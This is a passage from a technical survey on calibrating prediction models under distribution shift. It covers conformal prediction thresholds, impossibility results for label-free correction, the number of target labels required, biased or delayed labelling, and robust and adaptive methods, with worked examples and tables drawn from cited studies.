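The average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.053 for PaLM 2 and from 0.109 to 0.074 for LLaMA. A single temperature learned from all the subjects left PaLM 2 at 0.063 and LLaMA at 0.099. Temperatures fitted to the labels of the same 20 questions increased the errors to 0.079 and 0.120. That comparison probably understates how much 20 labels can help, because the researchers chose each temperature by its measured calibration error, which is unreliable in small samples, rather than by log loss.

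Li and colleagues also tried to find a confidence level above which at least 90% of PaLM 2's answers were correct. Their method succeeded for 85% of the mixtures, compared with 47% when they used the 20 labels directly. On a different task, they left ten of the 150 combinations of language and genre out of training. Their method succeeded for 74% of mixtures of those ten, compared with 43% using 20 labels.

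This is good evidence that a few unlabelled questions can reveal which known correction to apply. The evidence is weaker for wholly unfamiliar topics, because the held-out combinations probably closely resembled some in the training data. The method also needs many labels from other topics, though none from the new one.

### Covariate shift alone is not enough

The impossibility result of Yang and colleagues applies when a developer knows that covariate shift holds but knows nothing else about the shift or about how answers depend on inputs. Suppose a method with a fixed sample size covers at least 90% of target cases under every possible covariate shift. They prove that its interval must then contain almost any given number with at least 90% probability, whatever the actual data. If answers can be any real number, the interval has at least a 90% chance of being infinitely wide.

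The reason is that the answer could change sharply with tiny changes in the input. Suppose house prices depend on whether the digit in some distant decimal place of the floor area is odd or even. Source houses mostly have an even digit there, and target houses mostly have an odd one. The relation between area and price is the same in both cities, so this is a covariate shift, but the developer can learn almost nothing about target prices from source prices. Since no two houses have exactly the same area, the developer can't rule this out from a finite sample without knowing which decimal place matters.

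The proof uses a prediction set as a test of covariate shift, which fails if the target's true answer lies outside the set. An earlier theorem shows that if a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 10% under every covariate shift, it can't detect any violation more than 10% of the time. The set must therefore usually contain the target's true answer even when target answers have nothing to do with the source.

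This result concerns exact guarantees for inputs and answers that vary continuously. It doesn't affect the doubly robust method's approximate guarantee or the exact guarantee of weighting with a known shift. If the shift is unknown, the developer needs a further assumption, for example that prices change smoothly with area.

### Two hospitals with the same X-rays

If the relation between inputs and answers can also change, classification has a similar problem. Doula proves that a label-free method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible target must, in the worst case, include at least 90% of the classes on average. If every case in the target belongs to class 1, the method must include class 1 with at least 90% probability, and the same applies to every other class. The method can't distinguish these targets if their inputs are the same, so it must include every class at least 90%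 of the time.

These targets are unrealistic, but Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that two much milder targets already cause a problem. The paper requires 90% coverage within every class, which is stricter than requiring it on average. Its two targets have the same inputs and source data but different hidden labels.

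Suppose each of two hospitals has 1,000 patients with the same X-rays:

| Patients | Pneumonia cases, first hospital | Pneumonia cases, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 400 with a clear shadow | 100 | 100 |
| 100 with a faint shadow | 0 | 100 |
| 500 with no shadow | 0 | 0 |

The score for pneumonia is 1 minus the model's probability. Among patients with a clear shadow, 90% score at most 0.60, whether or not they have pneumonia. Every patient with a faint shadow scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.60 therefore covers 90 of the 100 pneumonia patients in the first hospital, as intended. In the second hospital, it covers only 90 of 200, or 45%.

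A method without target labels must treat both hospitals alike. To reach 90% coverage in the second hospital, it must cover 180 pneumonia patients. Even if it covers all 100 with a clear shadow, it must also include pneumonia in the prediction sets of at least 80 patients with a faint shadow. It must then do the same in the first hospital, where no patient with a faint shadow has pneumonia, so the sets there are larger than necessary by an average of at least 80/1,000, or 0.08 classes per patient.

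In general, let m be the share of patients with a faint shadow and μ the share with both a clear shadow and pneumonia. With θ = m/(m + μ), the extra set size is at least

m(θ − α)/θ,

provided that θ is greater than α. Here m and μ are both 0.1, θ is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.08. More unlabelled X-rays would not reduce this cost. If the developer knew that the hospital was one of these two, a single label from a patient with a faint shadow would settle the question. Han and colleagues also work out how many labels are needed when there are many more possibilities.

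### When separate source thresholds help

Han and colleagues tested the separate class thresholds described earlier on real data. These thresholds need only source labels and are valid under label shift. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a single source threshold and the second is for separate class thresholds. The goal was 90% coverage, and "weakest tenth" means the average coverage of the 10% of classes with the lowest coverage.

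| Change | Average coverage | Weakest tenth | Worst class | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, noise added | 84% → 82% | 56% → 71% | 39% → 67% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| NTU recordings of human actions, new people | 88% → 88% | 74% → 81% | 70% → 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| NTU recordings, new camera angle | 92% → 93% | 83% → 90% | 80% → 88% | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| NTU to N-UCLA, a different sensor | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0.1% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
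| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 98% → 97% | 82% → 89% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 97% → 95% | 87% → 78% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

Separate thresholds helped the weakest classes considerably on the noisy photographs. With the new sensor they did almost nothing, and for at least one kind of action the prediction sets almost never included the correct label. On DomainNet they improved the worst class but lowered coverage in the weakest tenth, and the sets nearly tripled in size. Han and colleagues note that one cannot predict from the source thresholds alone which of these outcomes will occur.

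Assuming the wrong kind of shift can reduce coverage. In a simulation of pure label shift, separate thresholds covered about 89% of the worst class. Weighting source cases by their inputs, as if the shift were a covariate shift, reduced this to between 80% and 87%, which was worse than no correction.

### What has to be assumed, and what can be checked

Label-free correction is sound only if something links the target's hidden answers to data the developer can see. The methods rely on different links, and target inputs can expose only some of their failures:

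| Method | What must hold | What unlabelled inputs can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by input, including TransCal | The answer given the input is unchanged, and the source includes every kind of target case | Kinds of target case that are missing from the source |
| Class weights, including LaSCal, or separate thresholds | The inputs within each class are unchanged | Inputs that no mix of the source classes could produce |
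| Entropy scaling and stricter source levels | Confidence falls enough to reflect the additional errors | The fall in confidence, but not the errors |
| Pseudo-labels with a safety margin | The margin is large enough for the target loss | How confident the model is, but not its loss |
| Few-shot recalibrator | Accuracy depends on the topic as it did in training | Whether the questions look unfamiliar |

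These checks can refute an assumption but never confirm it. If many insects in the meadow have a build that no forest beetle or butterfly has, the change is not a pure label shift. If every build in the meadow also occurs in the forest, the change may be a label shift, a covariate shift or neither. In the two-hospital example, any check on the X-rays gives the same result in both hospitals.

The best support for an assumption therefore comes from knowing how the shift arose. Covariate shift holds by construction if a developer selected the source cases from the target using only recorded inputs and gave every kind of case some chance of selection. If two sensors recorded the same scene, both images have the same correct label, although this doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence will track its errors. A developer who knows only that the inputs have changed has no such support.

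As with related data, a few target labels provide only a partial check. A developer could label 30 random target cases and reject a correction meant to give 90% coverage if seven or more prediction sets miss the answer. This test would reject a correction with only 60% coverage 98% of the time, but it would reject one with 80% coverage only 39% of the time.

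## How many target labels are enough

Nine target labels are enough to set a valid threshold for 90% coverage, but thirty are too few to check a label-free correction reliably. The number needed depends on what the developer wants to guarantee. It takes more labels to guarantee coverage for the one calibration sample the developer has, or in every class, than to guarantee it on average over many possible samples.

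### The smallest usable sample

Split conformal prediction gives a finite threshold only if its rank, k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, is at most n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

This gives 9 labels for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

A few more labels can make the sets larger. With 9 labels and a 90% goal, the threshold is the largest score, and coverage averages exactly 90%. With 18 labels, the threshold is still the largest score, but coverage averages 18/19, or 94.7%. With 19, the developer can use the second-largest score, and average coverage returns to 90%. Samples of 9, 19, 29 and so on therefore avoid average coverage above the 90% goal.

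### How much coverage varies between samples

A particular calibration sample can give coverage above or below the average. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Vovk with working out the exact distribution of that coverage. The distribution is the same for every model and population as long as no scores tie.

Let F(q) be the share of target cases whose true answer has a score of q or less. This is the coverage of a threshold q. If we replace each calibration score S by F(S), the results are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The developer's coverage is the k-th smallest of them. It is at most x exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most x, so

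P(coverage ≤ x) = P(Bin(n, x) ≥ k),

where Bin(n, x) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability x. This is the distribution function of a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) variable. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average coverage that the rank argument gave. If scores can tie, coverage tends to be higher than this law implies.

The table applies the law to a 90% goal. The last column gives the half-width in the example where half the target cases are easy and half are hard. The ideal single margin in that example is 3.85.

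| Target labels | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage in the middle 90% of samples | Chance of coverage below 90% | Half-width in the middle 90% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 71.7% to 99.4% | 39% | 2.0 to 7.6 |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 84.7% to 94.4% | 46% | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% | 49% | 3.6 to 4.1 |

One in twenty samples of nine labels gives a margin that covers less than about 72% of the target population. In the example, the uncorrected source margin of 1.93 covered 71% of the target, so about one in twenty developers who labelled nine target cases would end up with a margin no better than the original.

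More labels make the typical shortfall below 90% coverage smaller, but they don't make a shortfall less likely. Its probability approaches one half as the distribution of coverage becomes symmetrical around 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 labels for most purposes, since coverage will then usually lie between 88% and 92%. The spread shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many. Keeping coverage within 1 percentage point of 90% in nine samples out of ten takes roughly 2,500 labels, and keeping it within half a point takes nearly 10,000. A developer who reweights source labels can roughly estimate the spread by using the effective sample size in place of the number of labels.

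Measured coverage varies even more, because the test cases are also a random sample. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, give the combined distribution, a beta-binomial. With 99 calibration labels and 100 test labels, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 4.2 points instead of 3.0. In their experiments, they set a reference threshold on a million cases and tested it on 1,000. At 90%, measured coverage would still vary by about 1 point, almost entirely because of the test cases.

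Holding back labels to measure coverage is often not worthwhile. If the prediction sets for 90 of 100 test cases contain the true label, an exact 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from 82% to 95%. The Beta distribution describes the likely coverage without any test labels, provided that the calibration sample is a random sample from the target population.

### Promising coverage for the sample at hand

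A hospital that calibrates a diagnostic model only once may prefer the PAC guarantee described earlier, such as 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. If the target labels come from a random sample, the developer only has to choose a higher rank for the threshold, without using weights or rejection sampling.

By the Beta law, the k-th smallest score gives coverage below 1 − α with probability P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k). The developer therefore picks the smallest k for which

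P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, here 0.05. The highest possible rank is n, and the largest score fails only if all n calibration cases fall within the best-scoring 90% of the population. This happens with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 29. With 28 labels or fewer, no finite threshold can carry this guarantee for every population.

With exactly 29 labels, the threshold has to be the largest score. With 46, the developer can leave one score above the threshold, and with 61, two. The table compares the rank with that of ordinary split conformal prediction:

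| Target labels | Rank for 90% on average | Rank for at least 90% with 95% confidence | Average coverage at the higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th | 29th | 96.7% |
| 46 | 43rd | 45th | 95.7% |
| 100 | 91st | 96th | 95.0% |
| 200 | 181st | 188th | 93.5% |
| 500 | 451st | 462nd | 92.2% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 916th | 91.5% |

The extra confidence makes the sets larger, especially when there are few labels. In the example with easy and hard cases, the typical half-width would be about 6 with 29 labels, 5.0 with 100 and 4.1 with 1,000.

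*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of guarantee for engineering models that replace slow simulations. In aircraft design, engineers may need a separate error margin for each region of the aircraft, and some regions have few simulated cases. The researchers simulated 10,000 calibration samples of 100 cases each. With ordinary conformal prediction and a goal of 90% coverage, about 46% of the samples gave coverage below 90%, and about 10% gave coverage below 86%.

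Their method takes a minimum coverage and a confidence level from the user, then searches for the rank that meets both. Their contribution is mainly a practical procedure with software, because the underlying statistics are older. Samuel Wilks studied them in 1941, and Vovk applied them to conformal prediction in 2012. One equation published with the method sets the probability of falling short of the minimum coverage to 95%, but the stated guarantee requires 5%, so a developer should implement the guarantee rather than copy the equation.

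Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues also point out that a user can lower the required coverage or confidence if the intervals are too wide. Ensuring at least 85% coverage with 95% confidence takes only 19 labels, and 90% coverage with 90% confidence takes 22. For a model already calibrated in the ordinary way, the Beta law gives the minimum coverage at any confidence level. With 100 labels and a 90% coverage goal, that minimum is about 85% at 95% confidence.

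### A target audit for every class

The label requirements grow when a developer wants at least 90% coverage in every class, with 95% confidence that no class falls short. Han and colleagues call their method for this a target audit. Unlike audited conformal prediction, it trains no second model. For K classes and a total failure probability δ, it works as follows:

1. Collect m labelled target cases from each class, and compute the score of the true class for each case. The number m can differ between classes.
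2. Allow each class a failure probability of δ/(2K).
3. If (1 − α)ᵐ is greater than δ/(2K), the class has too few labels, so set its threshold to infinity.
4. Otherwise, use the k-th smallest score in the class, where k is the smallest rank for which P(Bin(m, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ/(2K).

The chance that at least one of the K classes falls short is at most the sum of their separate chances, δ/2. Han and colleagues use the other half of δ to bound how far coverage can exceed the goal.

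With 60 classes, each class is allowed to fail with probability 0.05/120, or about 1 in 2,400. A finite threshold then requires 0.9ᵐ to be at most 1/2,400, where m is the number of labels per class. This takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. The number per class rises slowly with the number of classes, from 57 for ten classes to 91 for 345.

A finite threshold can still be much too high. Han and colleagues prove that the audit brings every threshold within ε of its ideal value using on the order of

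log(K/δ)/ε² labels per class,

if scores are not too sparse near the ideal thresholds. At a fixed confidence level, the total is of the order K log K/ε². They also prove that no method can improve on this order in the worst case if it fixes the number of labels from each class in advance.

In the label requirement K log K/ε², the factor K appears because a label from one class provides little information about the scores of another. The factor 1/ε² means that halving the error takes four times as many labels. The logarithm appears because all K thresholds must be accurate at once. The chance of misjudging one class by ε falls exponentially as its labels increase, so a small increase in labels per class offsets the added risk from having more classes.

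Han and colleagues ran simulations with 5 to 300 classes to find the sample size at which the audit succeeded 90% of the time. They found it in 71 of 72 settings, and it was between 0.84 and 2.22 times log(K/δ)/ε². The formula is therefore a fair guide to the rough sample size but not the exact number.

The number of labels needed depends on how much excess coverage the developer will accept. With 60 classes and at most 5 percentage points of excess in any class, a simple bound in the paper gives about 6,200 labels per class. A closer approximation to the binomial probabilities gives roughly 1,200 per class, which is still about 72,000 in total.

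### The audit on recordings of human actions

Han and colleagues tried the audit on the NTU recordings described earlier, where the model must recognise 60 actions performed by new people. They repeated the labelling and testing 200 times. The table compares the audit's sets with those from ordinary per-class thresholds fitted to the same target labels. The algorithm determines the ranks.

| Target labels per class | Score used as the threshold | Set size, relative to ordinary thresholds | Audits with measured coverage above 90% in every class |
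|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | Largest | 4.4 times | 91% |
| 99 | Second-largest | 2.9 times | 81% |
| 149 | Fourth-largest | 2.3 times | 78% |

Using the largest of 79 scores gives average coverage of 98.75%, far above the 90% goal, and a single badly misjudged recording can set the threshold for its whole class. The sets shrink once the audit can ignore a few extreme scores. The percentages in the last column are below the guaranteed 95% because the researchers measured coverage on limited test data. With 60 classes, at least one measured figure will often fall below 90% by chance. In simulations where they could calculate coverage exactly, the audit met its guarantee in all 360 settings.

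Ordinary class thresholds need fewer labels, but when set from too few target labels they can do worse than those set from source labels. With 19 target labels per class, average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes was 75.7%, and the sets contained an average of 7.0 of the 60 actions. Class thresholds set from source labels gave 79.3% coverage with an average of 4.6 actions. Target labels began to give better coverage of the weakest classes than source labels at about 42 per class, or 2,520 in total.

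Small samples explain this result. Each source threshold was based on about 334 cases, so these thresholds varied little, although they were wrong for some classes. The target thresholds were right on average but varied so much that some classes got poor coverage by chance. Even with all the available target labels, at least 161 per class, the weakest tenth (the six lowest of 60 measured values) averaged only 83.6% coverage. Noise in the test also accounts for part of this shortfall, because selecting the lowest values favours those that were low by chance.

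### The cost of rare classes

These counts apply when the developer can obtain a set number of labels from each class. This is easy for groups defined by the input, such as patients over 65, because the developer can see who belongs before paying for a label. But a case's class is usually unknown until somebody labels it. If 2% of patients have a disease, the developer must label 450 random patients on average to find nine with the disease, and 1,450 to find 29.

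Looking for cases only among patients the model flags as likely to have the disease would be cheaper, but the sample would leave out the cases the model misses, and the threshold would be too low.

Chance adds to the cost. For labels that arrive at random, Han and colleagues prove that N labels are enough if, for every class,

N ≥ max{2b, 8 ln(2K/δ)}/π,

where π is the class's share of the target and b is the number of labels it needs, calculated with half the failure probability. The factor of 2 allows for classes that turn up less often than expected.

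One simulation had 345 classes, each needing 91 labels for a finite threshold. Collecting them class by class would take 31,395 labels. The most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. With 31,395 randomly drawn labels, an average of 59% of the classes had too few. For a 90% chance that every class had enough, the random sample had to be large enough to contain, on average, about 137 examples of the rarest class, which is 1.5 times the required 91. That is about 184,000 labels if class frequencies fall by a constant ratio from each class to the next.

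### Labels for correcting probabilities

A correction with one or two parameters can improve stated probabilities using far fewer labels, but it has no comparable guarantee. In the Laya experiment, 10 to 20 labels for each kind of decision were enough for a large improvement.

The number of labels needed depends on how bad the original probabilities are. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 0.9 but is right 70% of the time. Fitting a temperature then amounts to replacing 0.9 with the observed frequency of correct answers, as long as that frequency is above 50%. With n labels, the frequency has a standard error of √(0.21/n). For 50 labels that is 6.5 points, much smaller than the original error of 20 points. Even six labels would reduce the average squared error.

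Suppose the model predicts 0.73 instead of 0.9. The original error is only 3 points, so a correction based on 50 labels would usually make the probability worse. The developer needs more than about 233 labels (0.21/0.03²) before the correction helps on average. A developer with a small sample should therefore correct large errors but be cautious about correcting small ones.

The poor results of Li and colleagues with 20 labels suggest that the fitting method matters too. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) used 1,024 labelled questions to fit temperatures for four language models. The method used only whether each stated probability was above a randomly chosen threshold, yet it achieved over 98% of the improvement from using the full probabilities. This suggests that about 1,000 labels are more than enough to fit one parameter, but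 it does not show how few would be enough.

Verifying a recalibration takes more labels than fitting it. A developer needs about 320 labelled cases with a stated probability of 70% to estimate the true frequency of the outcome among such cases to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. More flexible corrections also need more labels to fit, as Sun and colleagues showed for binning.

### Label counts by promise

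The counts for coverage assume random labels from the target, or random labels within each class where the table gives a number per class.

| What the developer wants | Target labels |
|---|---|
| Finite sets with 90% coverage on average | 9 |
| Finite sets with 95% coverage on average | 19 |
| Coverage of at least 90% with 95% confidence | 29, with sets that shrink as labels are added |
| Coverage of at least 95% with 95% confidence | 59, with sets that shrink as labels are added |
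| Average coverage of 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between samples | 99 |
| The same, with a standard deviation of about 1 point | 999 |
| Coverage within 1 point of 90% in nine samples out of ten | About 2,500 |
| Finite sets with 90% average coverage in each of 60 classes | 9 per class, 540 in total |
| At least 90% coverage in all 60 classes with 95% confidence | 74 per class, 4,440 in total |
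| The same, with at most 5 points of excess coverage in any class | Roughly 1,200 per class, 72,000 in total |
| A large reduction in serious overconfidence by temperature scaling | Perhaps 10 to 50, with no guarantee |
| A check that a stated 70% is right to within 5 points | About 320 with that stated probability |

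## When the labelled sample does not match the target

These label counts assume that the calibration sample is drawn randomly from the target. In practice, some cases never get a label and others get one too late. The target can also change after calibration, sometimes because people act on the model's predictions. Collecting more labels in the same way does not correct any of these problems.

### Labels that depend on the outcome

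Weights can correct for selection that depends on recorded inputs, but selection can also depend on the answer itself. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks ill in a way that the record doesn't show.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated how a mismatched labelled sample affects measured calibration. They generated 10,000 cases and used each case's exact probability as the model's prediction, so the model was perfectly calibrated. In one scenario, they kept the labels of all negative cases but only half of the positive ones. The model then appeared to overestimate the risk on the labelled cases.

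A model might assign a 70% risk of disease to 100 patients, 70 of whom have the disease. If the labelled sample includes all 30 healthy patients but only 35 of the 70 with the disease, then 54% of the 65 labelled patients have it. Recalibrating on these labels would replace a correct 70% with 54%.

The researchers then weighted each labelled case by one over its chance of having a label. Positive cases got a weight of 2 and negative cases a weight of 1, which restored the true calibration curve. The researchers had set these chances themselves, but a hospital would have to estimate them, and it can't tell from its labelled cases alone how many positive cases are missing.

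When selection depended only on the inputs, the calibration curve stayed correct without weights, because the model's probabilities were exact for every input. Accuracy on the labelled cases still differed from the true accuracy of 75%. It was 63% when hard cases were more likely to keep their labels and 85% when easy cases were.

Corbin and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake. A model fitted to the selected labels would predict a risk of 54% for the 100 patients, and would look well calibrated on further labels selected the same way.

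### Labels that arrive late

Delayed labels can cause the same problem. Suppose 10% of two-year loans default, at an even rate over the two years. One year after a group of loans begins, the lender knows about half of the defaults but can't yet be sure that any of the other loans will be repaid, so every label so far is a default. If the lender waits the full two years, the sample is no longer skewed toward defaults, but it describes people who borrowed two years ago.

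Late labels do less harm if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that the guarantee for its error-monitoring method still holds in that case, under some further conditions.

### When the model's use changes the sample

Corbin and colleagues also studied models that predict the results of three common laboratory tests. The models are meant to tell doctors when a result is so predictable that the test is unnecessary. If doctors skip those tests, the cases that are easiest to predict no longer get labels. In simulations with real hospital records, this made the models look up to 20% worse at ranking patients by risk than they were. A hospital might withdraw a useful model as a result.

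The researchers solved this by withholding a small share of the warnings at random. If that share is 5%, each case with a withheld warning gets a weight of 20. The weighted results matched the models' true performance, but the effective sample is smaller. Suppose the model would issue warnings for 6,000 of 10,000 orders. About 300 of those 6,000 tests still take place, along with the other 4,000, and the effective sample size is about 800.

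Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a sepsis warning leads to early treatment that works, fewer of the patients with warnings will develop sepsis, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk. Withholding some warnings would reveal the risk without treatment, but would be hard to justify ethically.

### A bound on lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the coverage that a mismatched sample can cost. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. For split conformal prediction with n calibration cases,

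coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

The quantity dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of all n + 1 scores, including the new case's, and the distribution of the same list after swapping the new score with case i's. If case i is an independent draw from the target, the swap does not change the distribution and dᵢ is 0. If 10 of 100 calibration cases come from an unrelated population, each of them has a dᵢ of at most 1, so the loss is at most 10/101, or about 10 percentage points.

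The proof extends the rank argument. We call a score high if it exceeds the 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores. The prediction set then misses exactly when the new score is high. The swap puts case i's score in the new case's place in the list and leaves the quantile unchanged. So the chance that the new score is high is at most the chance that case i's score is high, plus dᵢ. At most a share α of the n + 1 scores are high, so averaging this inequality over all of them gives the bound.

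The bound is loose in this example. Coverage is lowest if the ten unrelated scores are all very small. The threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 scores, so it is then the 81st smallest of the other 90. Coverage is 81/91, or 89%, so the real loss is at most about 1 point.

The bound is more informative when every case is slightly unrepresentative, as when the population drifts. Barber and colleagues suggest giving older cases smaller weights, fixed in advance. The loss is then at most the weighted sum of the dᵢ, divided by 1 plus the sum of the weights. Suppose a developer has one label from each of the last 99 days, and dᵢ grows by 0.002 for each day of age. With equal weights, the bound on the loss is 9.9 points. If each day's weight is 5% smaller than the next day's, the bound falls to 3.7 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 39.

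If the data are exchangeable after all, these weights do not reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues also prove a similar limit on excess coverage. Without further assumptions, a developer can't tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. It tends to be too low if errors are growing over time and too high if they are shrinking.

### Widening the sets in advance

A developer who expects a mismatch can make the sets larger from the start. Suppose all the calibration cases come from one population and future cases from another, and the total variation distance between their score distributions is at most 0.05. The probability that a score exceeds any given threshold then differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two populations. A threshold at the 95% quantile misses 5% of cases in the calibration population, so it misses at most 10% in the target. To keep 90% coverage,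 the developer therefore uses the 95% quantile instead of the 90% one. With 100 labels, this means the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st.

Sometimes the developer can work out a limit on the total variation distance between the labelled cases and the target. If they draw target cases at random but can't obtain labels for 5% of them, the distance is at most 0.05, whatever the reason for the missing labels. If the missing share is 10% or more, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage without a further assumption, because the prediction sets might leave out the true label for every unlabelled case.

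In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to other measures of distance. They consider every target population within a distance ρ of the calibration population and find the threshold that works for the worst of them. They show that this threshold is always an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, but at a stricter level.

One of their measures is the chi-square divergence, the average of (w − 1)² over the calibration population, where w is the likelihood ratio, here for the input and answer together. If a threshold misses a share m of the calibration population, it misses at most

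m + √(ρm(1 − m))

of the target. This is because the increase in the miss rate equals the covariance between w and an indicator of a miss, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. (A formula in the paper has an extra factor of 2 under the root, which belongs to a definition with half the square.) With ρ = 0.01 and a 95% coverage goal, the developer would use the 96.8% quantile.

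### Choosing the size of the ball

Cauchois and colleagues choose ρ by looking for weak spots in the calibration sample. They reason that a future target may differ from the sample about as much as parts of the sample differ from one another. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Pick many random directions in the space of inputs, such as a mixture of age and blood pressure.
2. For each direction, find the range of values with the lowest coverage that still contains a minimum share of the cases, such as a third.
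3. Raise the threshold until coverage in that range reaches the goal for most directions, such as 95% of them.
4. Set ρ to the size of the ball that this threshold protects against.

A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which the scores increase most. The researchers describe the approach as well motivated but heuristic, because a future change could be larger than any variation in the sample.

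They tested it on newer versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other researchers had built the new versions by carefully following the original procedures. Even so, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images when the goal was 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images when the goal was 90%. The robust method increased coverage in both tests, and its prediction sets were not much larger.

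### Limits on hidden selection

A sensitivity model limits how strongly labelling can depend on unrecorded factors. In a simple version, the developer assumes that no case is more than Γ times as common in the target as in the labelled sample, so no case's chance of being labelled is less than 1/Γ of the average chance. If the average is 20% and the minimum is 10%, Γ is 2.

The miss rate in the target is then at most Γ times the miss rate in the labelled population, so the developer calibrates at an error rate of α/Γ instead of α. For Γ = 2 and a 90% coverage goal, this means using the 95% quantile. The argument holds for any sample size, but a finite threshold needs at least Γ/α − 1 labels, which for 90% coverage is 19 when Γ = 2 and 99 when Γ = 10.

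The developer can first weight the labelled sample to correct for differences in the recorded inputs. The developer can then allow each true weight to differ from its estimate by up to a factor of Γ, and calibrate for the worst case within that range. The PAC method likewise calibrates for the worst case within its weight intervals.

The developer cannot estimate Γ from the labels, but can compare possible values with the effect of recorded factors, for example by checking how much the chance of being tested varies with age. It also helps to report the largest Γ for which the sets are still small enough to be useful.

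The choice of assumption has a large effect on width. In the example with easy and hard cases, hard cases are five times as common in the target as in the source. Suppose the developer has a large labelled sample from the source and knows only the exact size of the shift by one of these measures:

| What the developer assumes | Quantile of the source scores | Half-width | Coverage in the target |
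|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 90% | 1.93 | 71% |
| No case is more than 5 times as common in the target | 98% | 3.85 | 90% |
| The chi-square divergence is at most 1.78 | 99.5% | 5.86 | 97% |
| The total variation distance between scores is at most 0.19 | None is high enough | Infinite | 100% |

The limit of 5 gives the ideal half-width because nearly all the misses are hard cases, which are five times as common in the target as in the labelled sample. The total variation ball includes targets in which 19% of cases have arbitrarily large errors, and no finite interval can protect against such targets.

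### Transport distances

A tiny change in a score adds as much to total variation distance as a huge one. Transport distances also depend on how far the scores move. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows every score to change by up to ε and a share ρ of cases to change without limit. The worst-case threshold is the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores, plus ε.

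In the earlier example of 19 house sales, suppose every error could grow by up to $5,000 and 5% of sales could change completely. The developer would add $5,000 to the largest error, $70,000, for a margin of $75,000 instead of $47,000.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on photographs of wild animals from new camera positions, with 182 possible classes. The best settings reached 90% coverage with about seven classes per set. But the researchers found those settings by measuring coverage on labelled target images, and they leave choosing ε and ρ automatically to future work. The threshold is infinite or useless once ρ reaches α.

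Their guarantee is for coverage averaged over calibration samples. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) raises the rank further so that the guarantee holds with high probability for the particular sample used. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0, 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% requires at least 59 labels, compared with 29 when there is no shift.

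In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) bound the lost coverage using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. They train the model to make this bound smaller instead of only widening its prediction sets. On six datasets, they reduced the gap between intended and actual coverage to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

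*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) compares the distribution of coverage across calibration samples with the Beta law that holds when there is no shift. Average coverage falls by at most the Wasserstein distance between the two. The approach also applies to labels that depend on one another. In an extreme case, 99 labels come from nine clinics, and all 11 scores from each clinic are the same. Coverage for patients at a new clinic still averages 90%, but its standard deviation is 9 points instead of 3, as if there were only nine labels.

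### Adapting to a target that keeps changing

If labels keep arriving after deployment, the developer can adjust the sets continually instead of guessing the size of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working rate αₜ. At each step, the method sets the threshold at the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores, observes the true answer and then updates the rate:

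αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. A success raises the rate by 0.0005, so the changes balance when there are nine successes for every miss. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls the method a feedback controller.

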